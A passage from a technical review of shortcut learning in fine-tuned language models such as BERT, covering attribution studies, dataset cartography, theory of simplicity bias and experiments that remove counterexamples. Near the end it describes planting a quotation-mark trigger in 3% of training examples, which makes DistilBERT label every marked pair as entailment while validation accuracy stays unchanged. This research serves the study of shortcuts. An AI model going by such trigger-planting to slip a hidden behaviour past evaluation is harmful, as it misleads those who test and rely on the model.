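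On MNLI, the word with the highest attribution was in the head for 25.3% of the training examples. At least one of the top two was in the head for 51.3%, and at least one of the top three for 66.0%. On FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against evidence, the three figures were 10.8%, 26.9% and 31.4%. Du and colleagues take this as evidence that the models overuse words associated with the labels.

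Judging that requires knowing how often randomly picked words would be in the head, which the paper doesn't report. Suppose 30% of the words in a typical example belong to the head. One random word would then be a head word 30% of the time, at least one of two 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), and at least one of three 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The last two figures match the MNLI results almost exactly, and the first is higher than the reported 25.3%. A 30% share is plausible because the head consists largely of words and punctuation marks that occur in most English sentences. The results could therefore be above, at or below chance.

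In MNLI examples labelled contradiction or neutral, the word with the highest attribution was in the hypothesis about 95% of the time. This is hard to explain by chance, because picking words at random would give that result only if the hypotheses contained about 95% of the words. The model seems to concentrate on the hypothesis, which is the sentence crowdworkers wrote.

Even so, these attributions don't strictly measure the importance of individual words. Du and colleagues put a bi-LSTM on top of BERT as the classification head and computed attributions only through that head. The head's inputs are BERT's output vectors, each of which already mixes in information from the rest of the text. A high score at the position of "the" could therefore reflect information from the whole sentence pair.

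The figures above also describe a trained model, so they don't show when the model learned its shortcuts. To study timing, Du and colleagues compared the model after the first epoch with the final model after six. An example scored zero if the two models predicted different labels. Otherwise, its score was the cosine similarity between their attributions, which is close to 1 when the same words mattered to both. The researchers then added a point if either of the two words with the highest attributions was in the head, and rescaled the sum to run from 0 to 1. They call the result the example's "shortcut degree" and use it in a training method called LTGR.

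They split MNLI into halves by this score and trained on one half after the other, checking validation accuracy ten times during the first epoch. When the high-scoring half came first, accuracy rose quickly, then fell when training switched to the other half. They infer that in ordinary training, with the examples shuffled, the model also learns the shortcut examples first.

There are several problems with this inference:

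- A high score partly means that the model's treatment of an example had settled by the end of epoch 1. Finding that such examples are quick to learn is close to circular, and an easy example without any shortcut would score highly too.
- Under the set-up that Du and colleagues describe, the encoder's weights stay frozen for the whole first epoch. The ten checks therefore show a new head learning from BERT's fixed vectors, before fine-tuning has changed the encoder at all.
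- The low-scoring half probably contains more mislabelled and unclear examples, and a long run of those would lower accuracy whether or not the other half had any shortcuts.

The experiment suggests that a head can quickly reach high accuracy using information pretraining has already put into the vectors, but it isn't good evidence that this accuracy comes from shortcuts.

### Attributions from epoch to epoch

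*Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses attributions in a similar way but without freezing the encoder. Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small pretrained models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on sentiment classification and on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. After each epoch, he ranked the words in the same 500 validation examples by attribution. Drift, *D*ₜ, is one minus the average correlation between the rankings at epochs *t* − 1 and *t*. The model counts as stable from the first epoch at which the average of *D*ₜ and *D*ₜ₊₁ is no higher than the run's median drift.

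Every run became stable at epoch 3, but the definition of stability nearly guarantees this. Five epochs give four drift values, *D*₂ to *D*₅. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of *D*₃ and *D*₄, which is also the quantity used in the rule at epoch 3. Any run with steadily falling drift would therefore become stable at epoch 3, whatever the model was learning. The early fall in drift is more informative than the epoch number.

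In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a made-up marker word that correlated with the label to 80% of the training examples and left the validation data clean. The marker's share of attribution peaked around epoch 3. DistilBERT's best validation accuracy on QNLI was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% without the marker. This drop was visible only because the validation data lacked the marker. If he had split off the validation set after adding the markers, both sets would have contained them, as happens with cues that are in a dataset from the start, and the same reliance could have raised the score. The paper is a short draft on small models, and all of its curves come from one attribution method.

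### Matched pairs of questions

A fairer test of what models learn first would use easy and hard versions of the same example. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built such pairs for reading comprehension, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. One question is "When did Luther graduate?" The full passage has two dates, 1501 for entering university and 1506 for receiving a master's degree, so the model has to connect "graduate" with receiving a degree. For the shortcut version, they deleted the sentence containing 1501, so a model that has only learned to answer "when" with a date gets it right.

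The first dataset has 6,306 training pairs. The second has 7,562 and tests word matching. In its shortcut version, the passage keeps a sentence that repeats most of the question's words, while the challenging version has only a paraphrase of that sentence.

Lai and colleagues first trained BERT-base on each version separately. On the first dataset, it needed 250 updates to reach an F1 score of 90% on its training data with the shortcut questions, and 350 with the challenging ones. They also masked part of BERT's last layer, so that only some of its 768 numbers could reach the classifier. BERT needed 96 of them to score 91% on the shortcut questions, and 384 on the challenging questions. The shortcut version is simpler to learn by both measures, though the difference in speed is modest.

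They then trained models on mixes of the two versions and tracked test scores on each. The shortcut score rose much faster at first, both for BERT and for BiDAF, an older reading model, opening a wide gap between the two scores. When 90% of the training questions were shortcut questions, the gap mostly stayed wide. When only 10% were, it stopped growing after a few hundred updates and in most cases narrowed a little. For example, the gap for BiDAF on the first dataset peaked at 27 points and fell to 24.

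Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions, the rest contribute too little to the loss to push the model towards a harder solution. The final scores fit this account. BiDAF scored 69% on challenging questions when it was trained only on challenging questions, and 55% when 90% of its training questions had a shortcut.

A simpler explanation for part of that drop is that, with 90% shortcut questions, the model sees only about 630 challenging ones instead of 6,306. It would probably do worse with so few even without the shortcut questions. Training on those 630 alone would separate the two effects. The early gap is also ambiguous, because removing the rival date makes a question easier for any reader, including one that understands the passage. Pairing the questions keeps topic, style and vocabulary roughly equal, which is better than comparing unrelated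 examples, but it can't keep difficulty equal.

### Easy examples and shortcut examples

The main objection to most evidence of this kind is that examples a model learns early may simply be easy, and the model may be getting them right without a shortcut. Some of the best support for this objection comes from dataset cartography, a method that sorts training examples by the model's predictions on them during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Dataset Cartography*, using RoBERTa-large.

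After each of *E* epochs, they recorded the probability *p*ₑ that the model gave to the correct label of a training example. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities and its variability is their standard deviation:

confidence μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ, variability σ = √( (1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)² ).

Three invented examples over three epochs show the regions that they distinguish.

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Region |
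|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.96, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.29 | ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | hard to learn |

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four datasets, including MNLI, and found that most examples in each were easy to learn. To see what each region of the map contributes, they trained new models on a third of the data at a time. They tested these models on held-out data and on a test set that other researchers collected independently. The table shows accuracy for MNLI and for WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions that need common sense.

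| Training data | WinoGrande, held-out | WinoGrande, independent | MNLI, held-out | MNLI, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% | 90.2% | 65.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% | 89.8% | 64.6% |
| The most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% | 90.1% | 66.9% |
| The highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% | not reported | not reported |

Training on the ambiguous third gave better results on the independent tests than training on the full dataset, and training on the easy third gave worse results than training on a random third. Both results would be expected if the easy examples were full of shortcuts, but also if they were sound and so repetitive that a model needed only a few of them.

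Easy examples help a model converge. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained only on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, the model never did better than chance. When they replaced a tenth of that subset with easy examples, it learned normally. Removing easy examples because they look suspicious could therefore do harm.

Human labels give the objection its most direct support. SNLI, the dataset on which MNLI was modelled, has five human labels for each example in its development set. The more confident the model was in an example, the more the annotators agreed on its label, so the examples that are easy for the model are mostly clear to people too.

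But agreement on the answer doesn't show how the model reached it. In an invented example, the premise is "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and the hypothesis is "The dog has never slept." Any annotator would call this a contradiction. A model could get it right by comparing the sentences or by noticing "never", and its confidence would be high from the first epoch either way. Sorting examples by how quickly the model learns them therefore can't identify shortcuts on its own.

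Low confidence, like the high loss in Tänzer and colleagues' experiment, can mark either a labelling error or a useful counterexample. Labelling errors do seem to be common among low-confidence examples. Two of the cartography researchers relabelled a sample of 50 SNLI examples that a simple classifier had flagged for low confidence, and judged 76% mislabelled or unclear, compared with 4% of examples it hadn't flagged.

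*SOI Matters* (2025) groups examples by their learning history over the epochs and plots the groups on a data map. It describes confidence as the average of the highest probability the model assigns to any label, correct or not. Under that definition, a model that is firmly wrong about a counterexample would count as confident, so maps from different papers aren't always comparable.

### Slow to learn, or wrong at first

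The direction of a model's early errors can help show whether they come from a shortcut or from the difficulty of the examples. When McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on HANS, nearly all of its errors were wrong predictions of entailment, the label associated with high word overlap. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that pattern.

Min and colleagues' model had the same pattern of errors after three epochs, and predicted entailment for 94.7% of the pairs. Together with its overall accuracy of 52%, this implies that it was right on about 97% of the pairs where overlap gives the correct answer and about 7% of those where overlap misleads. In Tu and colleagues' curves, accuracy on HANS rises over the following epochs while accuracy on MNLI stays flat. These two findings are the best evidence here that BERT relies on a cue first and that further training partly corrects this.

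*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a clearer version of the same pattern in the pretraining of OLMo2, a text-generating model. It tested saved checkpoints on prompts with and without negation. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and stabilised. The proposed explanation is that parts of the network that favour the positive answer form early. Image classifiers can show a similar order. In an experiment with coloured digits in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the network learned the colour cue quickly, and digit shape became dominant only later.

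*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), a theoretical study of small networks, finds that learning the cue and learning the core feature can overlap, and that the network keeps the cue after it has learned the core feature. A model therefore may not drop the shortcut before it learns the task. BERT's scores are compatible with this. Even with up to 20 epochs of training, it got only about a quarter of the misleading HANS pairs right, if that estimate is correct.

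## Why gradient descent picks up simple cues first: theory

In Tu and colleagues' training runs, BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off several epochs before its accuracy on counterexamples did. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. Theoretical work tries to explain what causes this tendency and when more training or data overcomes it. Most of the mechanism can be seen in a model with only two weights.

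### A model with two weights

Let the label *y* be +1 or −1, and let the cue *a* also be +1 or −1, with *a* = *y* in a share α of the examples. The model receives two numbers,

x = (β_c · *y*, β_s · *a*).

The first is the core feature, which always has the same sign as the label. The second is the cue. The constants β_c and β_s set how large each feature is in the input. The model multiplies the two numbers by weights w_c and w_s, adds the results to get a score, and predicts the sign of the score. Multiplying the score by the label gives the margin, which is positive when the prediction is correct:

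*m* = w_c β_c + w_s β_s when the cue is right, and *m* = w_c β_c − w_s β_s on counterexamples.

With the logistic loss, the model gives the correct label a probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). In a step of gradient descent, each example moves the weights in the direction *y*·x, in proportion to 1 − *p*. Examples that the model already gets right with confidence therefore barely move the weights.

If both weights start at zero, *p* is one half for every example, and the first step depends only on the average of *y*·x. For the core feature, this average is β_c. For the cue, it is β_s in a share α of the examples and −β_s in the rest, which averages to β_s(2α − 1). With learning rate η, the weights after one step are

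(w_c, w_s) = (η/2) · (β_c, β_s(2α − 1)).

With β_c = 1, β_s = 2, α = 0.95 and η = 1, the weights after one step are 0.5 and 0.9. The margin is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 when the cue is right and 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3 when it is wrong. The model is therefore 95% accurate overall but gets every counterexample wrong, even though a perfect feature was available.

The cue wins because it is twice as large, and size counts twice. A larger input gets a larger weight, and that weight then multiplies the larger input. The model therefore gets counterexamples wrong after the first step whenever

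β_s²(2α − 1) > β_c².

In this example, that is 3.6 against 1. The table continues the same run, using all the data at every step.

| Step | Core contribution (w_c β_c) | Cue contribution (w_s β_s) | Margin on counterexamples | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.80 | −1.30 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.99 | 2.18 | −1.19 | 95% |
| 21 | 1.89 | 1.91 | −0.02 | 95% |
| 22 | 1.94 | 1.89 | +0.05 | 100% |

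Accuracy stays at 95% for 21 steps while the weights keep changing. After the first step, each ordinary example pushes on the weights with strength 0.09, compared with 0.79 for each counterexample. Because counterexamples make up only 5% of the data, their combined push against the cue takes a few steps to outweigh the ordinary examples' push in its favour. Both groups push the core weight up, and it eventually overtakes the cue's weight.

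The length of the plateau depends mainly on how rare the counterexamples are. If they make up 1% of the data instead of 5%, the same model needs more than a hundred steps to get them right.

### What long training changes

If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, long training on this kind of loss moves the weights towards the maximum-margin solution. This is the direction that makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible, for weights of a given overall length. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, credits the convergence result to Soudry and colleagues (2018), among others.

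In the two-weight model with counterexamples, the smallest margin is w_c − 2w_s. Any positive weight on the cue lowers it, so the maximum-margin solution puts all the weight on the core feature. Gradient descent approaches this solution only in the relative size of the weights. The cue's contribution to the score settles at ½ ln(α/(1 − α)), about 1.47 here, while the core feature's contribution keeps growing, though ever more slowly. The model never unlearns the cue, but the cue's share of the score keeps shrinking.

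With α = 1, no training example penalises the cue. Every example pushes the weights in the direction (1, 2), so they keep that direction from the first step onwards. This direction also maximises the smallest margin, which is now w_c + 2w_s. On a new counterexample, the core feature contributes 1 and the cue −4, so the model gets it wrong however long it trains.

A few counterexamples don't guarantee a good solution either if the model can memorise them. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 5 of them counterexamples, and every example also has its own input, which equals 10 for that example and zero for all others. The model can use these inputs to memorise individual examples. In the maximum-margin solution, scaled so that every training margin is 1, the core feature adds 0.26 to each example's margin, while the cue adds 0.53, or subtracts 0.53 on counterexamples. Memorisation adds 1.27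 on the training counterexamples. New counterexamples don't have a memorised input, so their margin is 0.26 − 0.53 = −0.27. The model therefore fits all its training data but misclassifies every new counterexample, which is an extreme version of what happened with Sagawa and colleagues' BERT.

### The condition for wide networks

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a similar result for neural networks, as groundwork for a method of choosing training data. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which a fixed function K(x, x′), the kernel, determines how much a training step on one example changes the score of another. They assume that separate parts of the network process the core feature and the cue, and that the kernel is the sum of a core part β_c·*yy*′ and a cue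 part β_s·*aa*′.

Their condition for simplicity bias is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. If it holds, the expected margin is positive on ordinary examples and negative on counterexamples for some period at the start of training. The expected score starts at zero, which corresponds to a loss of ln 2, so the loss falls below that value on ordinary examples and rises above it on counterexamples.

This condition has no squares because β here is a feature's strength in the kernel, whereas in the two-weight model it is the size of an input. In a linear model, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs, which for the two-weight model is β_c²·*yy*′ + β_s²·*aa*′. Each kernel strength is therefore the square of an input size, and substituting the squares into Fazla and Hashemi's condition gives β_s²(2α − 1) > β_c². Their more general theorem, in which each example has its own feature strengths, also produces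 the squares when those strengths are the same for all examples.

The difference matters for their check on synthetic data. They train a linear model on inputs where the core feature has size β_c and the cue has size β_s, and report that its behaviour on counterexamples changes where the condition without squares predicts. For these inputs, that condition compares the two weights after the first step, rather than the features' contributions to the score. With β_c = 1, β_s = 1.2 and α = 0.9, the cue has the smaller weight (0.96 against 1) but the larger contribution (1.15 against 1), so the model gets counterexamples wrong. The two conditions are hard to tell apart when the correlation is strong. At α = 0.95 they disagree only when the cue is between about 1.05 and 1.11 times the size of the core feature, so a plot could easily seem to confirm either.

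Fazla and Hashemi also conclude that any difficulty score that rises with an example's loss will mostly reflect whether the cue is right for that example. This supports the worry that learning history can't separate hard examples from counterexamples. But their theorem covers only an initial period of unknown length, and their argument that the effect persists throughout training is less formal. The version of the theorem that lets feature strengths vary between examples also allows exceptions, since a counterexample's loss can fall from the start if its core feature is unusually strong or its cue is weak.

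### A cue that is simpler than the task

In the two-weight model, the cue is larger than the core feature but no simpler, because the model can read each directly as a single number. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, uses a more complicated core feature. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called XOR (exclusive or). The third number is the cue, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random.

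Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself. Each is equally often positive and negative whether the label is +1 or −1, so the average that determined the first step of the two-weight model is zero for both. For the cue, the average is 1 − 2λ. A linear model would learn the cue immediately but could never learn XOR.

LaBonte and Muthukumar train a network with one hidden layer, which can learn XOR. Each hidden neuron has a list of input weights w and an output weight *a* (not the cue this time). It computes max(0, w·x) and passes on the result multiplied by *a*. The network starts from small random weights and sees a fresh batch of examples at every step, so it can't memorise any of them. The analysis follows how much of each neuron's weight points towards the cue and how much towards XOR, through three phases:

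- **Alignment.** In a very short first phase, the sign of each neuron's weight on the cue comes to match the sign of its output weight. Neurons that raise the score now respond more strongly when the cue is +1, and neurons that lower it respond more strongly when the cue is −1.
- **Growth.** The weight on the cue then grows exponentially. The weight on XOR grows at a similar proportional rate but from a much smaller base. The push towards the cue depends on the size of the output weight, whereas the push towards XOR depends on how well the neuron already happens to match the XOR pattern, which in a random list of *d* weights is smaller by a factor of roughly √*d*. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is simply the value of the cue on almost every input.
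- **Suppression.** Most of the training time belongs to the last phase. Ordinary examples now have large margins, so they push only weakly. This slows the growth of the cue and nearly stops the growth of XOR. The counterexamples still push hard, but there are too few of them to matter.

The main theorem describes the network at the end of this last phase. With probability approaching 1 as *d* grows, accuracy is at least 1 − *d*^(−C) on ordinary examples and at most *d*^(−C) on counterexamples, where C is a large constant, so the two accuracies tend to 100% and 0%. Without the cue, the same kind of network would have learned XOR in the same number of steps, up to a small factor in one version of the result. The cue is therefore learned first and also delays a feature that the network could otherwise have learned in that time.

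The theorem needs the counterexamples to become vanishingly rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. A share of 1/√*d* would qualify, but a fixed 5% would not. The reason lies in the update for the cue's weight during the last phase, which is roughly

change in w_cue = η · w_cue · (1 − λ − ψ(γ)),

where γ is the average size of the margins and ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ)). As γ grows, 1 − ψ(γ) falls, reaching about 1/log *d* by the end of the analysis. If λ were larger than that, the bracket would turn negative and the cue's weight would start to shrink. The first two phases don't need this assumption.

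### When counterexamples keep a constant share

The theorem doesn't cover datasets with a fixed share of counterexamples, which are more realistic, and the evidence for that case is preliminary. The cue's weight grows past the point where the bracket is zero and then shrinks, so it interferes less with learning XOR. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations, with *d* = 100 and ten neurons, several neurons began to pick up XOR around step 500 when λ was large enough. The network then split into neurons that used the cue and neurons that used XOR, with more using XOR at higher values of λ. At the larger values, the networks eventually classified both groups perfectly.

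They also derive a formula for how long this takes, for a simplified version with a single neuron. Let γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ), and let *s* be the neuron's initial weight on XOR. Its weight on XOR overtakes its weight on the cue at time

τ = ln(√γ* / *s*) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With *s* = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.05, the formula gives about 250 steps for λ = 0.1, 1,200 for λ = 0.01 and 8,100 for λ = 0.001. As in the two-weight model, the wait grows almost in proportion to the rarity of the counterexamples. The formula assumes that the cue's weight has already settled and ignores the effect of the growing XOR weight on the margins, so it is more useful for comparing values of λ than for predicting the length of a run.

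Both models plausibly explain Tu and colleagues' curves. They also suggest that stopping training early is most harmful when counterexamples are rare but the language model would eventually have learned from them.

### How much data a complex feature needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice between features by the amount of data, without following the weights step by step. They treat learning as a form of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of *N* examples when the recipient already has the inputs. One way is to send a rule for predicting the labels, and then whatever corrections the rule needs. The total cost in bits is

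cost = (bits to describe the rule) + *N* × (average bits per label, given the rule).

If a rule gives the correct label a probability *p*, encoding that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. Better predictions therefore mean fewer bits for the labels, but a rule that predicts well may itself take many bits to describe. The idealised learner picks the rule with the smallest total of bits for the rule and the labels.

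Suppose a rule based on a cue takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, while the core rule takes 2,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the cue rule's errors takes another 0.469 bits per label (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1), whereas the core rule needs no corrections.

| Training examples | Cost of the cue rule | Cost of the core rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 bits | 2,000 bits |
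| 4,051 | 2,000 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 4,790 bits | 2,000 bits |

Below about 4,050 examples, using the cue gives the shorter description. If the cue were right 99% of the time, encoding the labels would take only 0.081 bits each, and the cue would give the shorter description up to about 23,500 examples. A more reliable cue is therefore still favored in larger datasets.

Nobody can compute the shortest possible description of a neural network, so Marty and colleagues estimate it by training a network on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicts the label. They add up the extra loss on new examples before the network has fully learned the feature. By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network can learn from few examples, which makes the account slightly circular as an explanation of why cues are easy to learn. The account is still testable, because measurements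 of each feature separately have to predict which one the network will use when both are present.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits, which the networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour served as a simple cue. Some experiments also used watermarks, small patterns that predict the label very well but that the network has to memorise one by one. With more data, networks switched from colour to digit shape, at roughly the dataset sizes the theory predicted. Across all experimental settings, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas in the theory they switch abruptly from one feature to the next.

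The watermarks show that more data doesn't always reduce reliance on shortcuts. As the dataset grew, networks first came to rely on digit shape, then switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive within the training data. Until then, simplicity bias had kept them from using this more complicated shortcut. In a text dataset, the counterpart might be the style of individual annotators, which would take many examples to learn but could predict labels well.

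This account considers the number of distinct examples but not training time, so it can't explain Tu and colleagues' curves, where the dataset stayed the same and only the number of epochs changed. Paren shows why time matters too, using synthetic tasks that extend XOR to longer strings of bits. When training was fixed at 10,000 updates, small Transformers (BERT's architecture) sometimes ended up less accurate when they had more distinct examples to learn from. Their accuracy on the training data was also low, so the problem was slow learning rather than overfitting. The effect weakened but didn't disappear when larger datasets also got more updates. A bigger dataset may therefore justify a more complex feature that a short run doesn't have time to find.

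### Predictivity and availability

The models so far define a simple feature in different ways, as a large input, a linear rule, or a rule that takes few examples to learn. Paren lists several more definitions from earlier work, such as features that a smaller network could learn or that a linear classifier could extract from the untrained network. There is no agreed definition, though many of these measures are probably correlated in practice.

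In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. A typical shortcut is less predictive than the core feature but more available.

To vary a feature's predictiveness and availability independently, Hermann and colleagues generated inputs from two hidden features. The core feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature did so at most 90% of the time. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, which is the same as raising β_s in the two-weight model. In further experiments, they made the core feature less available by passing it through layers of a random network, so the model had to undo the distortion.

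Neither feature was perfect, so the best possible classifier could use both, and some reliance on the shortcut was justified. The researchers therefore measured shortcut bias as the model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. This is fairer than counting any use of the weaker feature as a mistake.

When both features were equally predictive, trained networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. For example, a shortcut with 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification produced a clear bias, which increased with network depth. ResNet-18, an image classifier, behaved similarly when the two features were coloured shapes and the less predictive shape took up more of the picture.

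Linear networks showed much less bias than networks with a nonlinear activation function. The two-weight model is also linear, yet it relies strongly on the amplified cue after one step. The difference is probably due to training time. When the classes overlap, as they do in these experiments, a linear model has a single best fit, and amplifying an input only reduces that input's weight in the best fit. Amplification therefore changes a linear model's predictions during training but not the predictions it converges to, while in nonlinear networks it can change both.

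Hermann and colleagues also offer a proof that, among very wide networks with one hidden layer, ReLU networks have an availability bias and linear ones do not. The proof rests on several approximations, and its measure of bias is rather indirect.

The measure is zero for a linear network almost by construction. In the theory, such a network has just one possible prediction function, so rescaling a feature in the test changes only the size of the predictions. That function still gives an amplified feature more influence, as the first step does in the two-weight model. The trained networks are therefore better evidence than the theorem that linear and nonlinear models differ.

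### From small networks to pretrained encoders

All of these theories describe networks much simpler than BERT, and none starts from pretrained weights. The XOR theorem covers one hidden layer, one cue and one core feature. Marty and colleagues assume that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features, and they trained their networks from random weights. Hermann and colleagues worked with synthetic data and images rather than text.

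Pretraining matters because it changes which features are simple. A new classification head starts with weights close to zero and takes the encoder's vectors as input, so its first steps resemble those of the two-weight model, with β_c and β_s now set by the encoder. Suppose pretraining doubles the core feature in the earlier example, from 1 to 2. The comparison after the first step becomes 4 for the core feature against 3.6 for the cue, so the model gets counterexamples right immediately. If pretraining doubles the cue as well, the comparison is 4 against 14.4, which is no improvement. The theory doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth for a given encoder and task.

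In the compression account, pretraining lowers the number of bits needed to describe a rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that this lets models learn complex features from less data, but they didn't test it. If the core rule in the invented example took 500 bits to describe instead of 2,000, the switch would come at about 850 examples instead of 4,050. Again, this helps only if pretraining doesn't shorten the cue's description by a similar amount.

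It isn't clear in advance whether BERT learns to compare two sentences' words more easily than their structures. A linear probe can find sentence structure in BERT's vectors, but whether one sentence entails another depends on how the two structures match, and a match between two properties is the kind of relation that XOR represents. Word overlap also depends on a comparison between the two sentences.

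The derivations above also assume plain gradient descent, whereas BERT is usually trained with Adam, which rescales the update for each weight. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of the gradient. In the two-weight model, that step therefore favours the cue whenever β_s > β_c and α is above one half. With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.6, the model classifies the counterexamples correctly after one step of plain gradient descent but incorrectly after one step of Adam. Adam may make the model rely more on a weakly correlated cue at the very start, but we can infer little from this about the rest of training.

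Finally, every example in these models contains the cue, but many cues in text are rare. If the cue is present in a share π of the examples and its input is zero in the rest, its average push falls to π·β_s(2α − 1). For complete word overlap in MNLI (π = 0.006, α = 0.89), with β_s = 2, the cue's contribution after the first step would be about 0.02 times that of a core feature of size 1. A cue this rare would have to be extremely available to dominate early training. BERT's errors on HANS are therefore more likely to come from a looser version of the cue, such as a high proportion of shared words, which occurs in far more of the training examples.

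## Experiments that plant or remove a cue

In the two-weight model, the share of counterexamples determines how long a cue dominates. To test this in real models, researchers can change that share by removing counterexamples from a dataset or adding a cue it didn't contain, and then fine-tune again. If nothing else differs between the runs, the change in the data must have caused the change in behaviour. Researchers can't establish that cause from training curves alone.

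### Removing counterexamples

Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise. They removed increasing numbers of these pairs, starting with the highest overlap, and fine-tuned several models on the remaining data. As a control, they removed the same numbers of training examples at random.

Accuracy on HANS fell as more counterexamples were removed. Once 6.4% of the training data had been removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and did no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest. Removing examples at random did not change accuracy on HANS.

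That 6.4% is roughly 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 non-entailment pairs with complete overlap. The models had probably also been learning from thousands of pairs with high but incomplete overlap, which fits the idea that BERT relies on a looser version of the cue.

The experiment shows that these pairs matter, but not exactly why. Removing them takes away examples that could teach a model to use sentence structure, and it also makes overlap a more reliable sign of entailment. Removing supporting pairs in the same proportion would have kept the cue's reliability constant and separated the two effects. Unlike the random control, the removal also lowers the share of non-entailment labels from about 67% to 64%, but that change seems too small to explain a fall to chance.

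A second removal experiment, on QQP, involved far fewer examples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP and three entailment datasets at once, with a shared encoder and a separate head for each dataset. This raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with complete overlap, 0.06% of QQP's 364,000 training pairs. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, so most of the gain from the extra datasets depended on those pairs.

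Removing 228 random pairs lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Most of that difference is probably noise between runs, because so few random examples can't matter much. The 7.7-point drop is much larger than that noise.

### The same data with different encoders

Changing the encoder while keeping the data fixed shows what pretraining contributes. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the same examples, including a few counterexamples. The table gives each model's accuracy, averaged over five random seeds.

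| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with random starting weights | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Better encoders did much better on HANS, even without added counterexamples or training designed to address word overlap. Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining enables a model to learn more from a small number of examples, but not to handle patterns missing from the fine-tuning data. The removal experiment supports this, since most pretrained models lost their advantage when the counterexamples were removed from the fine-tuning data.

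The cause of RoBERTa's lead over BERT is less clear, because its pretraining differed in more than the amount of text.

Tu and colleagues also report that RoBERTa improved mainly on general word overlap, the kind of counterexample that is most common in MNLI. Their numbers don't show this very clearly, because the improvement was almost as large on the kinds that are rare in MNLI. RoBERTa-base scored 12.7 points higher than BERT-base on general overlap, 10.9 on complete grammatical units and 11.2 on unbroken stretches. RoBERTa may carry over what it learns from one kind to the others, or it may already represent sentence structure better before fine-tuning.

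On PAWS, pretraining helped very little. Even the best pretrained model was only two points above the network with random starting weights. (RoBERTa-large also varied a lot between seeds on QQP itself, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points.)

### A quotation mark that overrides the sentence

Planting a cue gives researchers even more control, because they decide how often it appears and how well it predicts the label. Du and colleagues used a straight double quotation mark, which is rare in MNLI. They put it at the start of the hypothesis in a random 10% of the entailment examples (about 13,000 examples, or 3% of the training set) and fine-tuned DistilBERT on the result.

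They tested DistilBERT on a harder selection of MNLI pairs, with the mark added to every hypothesis. It labelled every pair as entailment, so it was right on 100% of the entailment pairs and 0% of the others. On ordinary MNLI pairs without the mark, its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained on unmodified data, so the usual validation score barely showed the problem.

The model classified most unmarked pairs correctly, so it had learned other features, and the mark overrode them. Du and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the result as evidence that these models rely exclusively on simple features strongly associated with a label.

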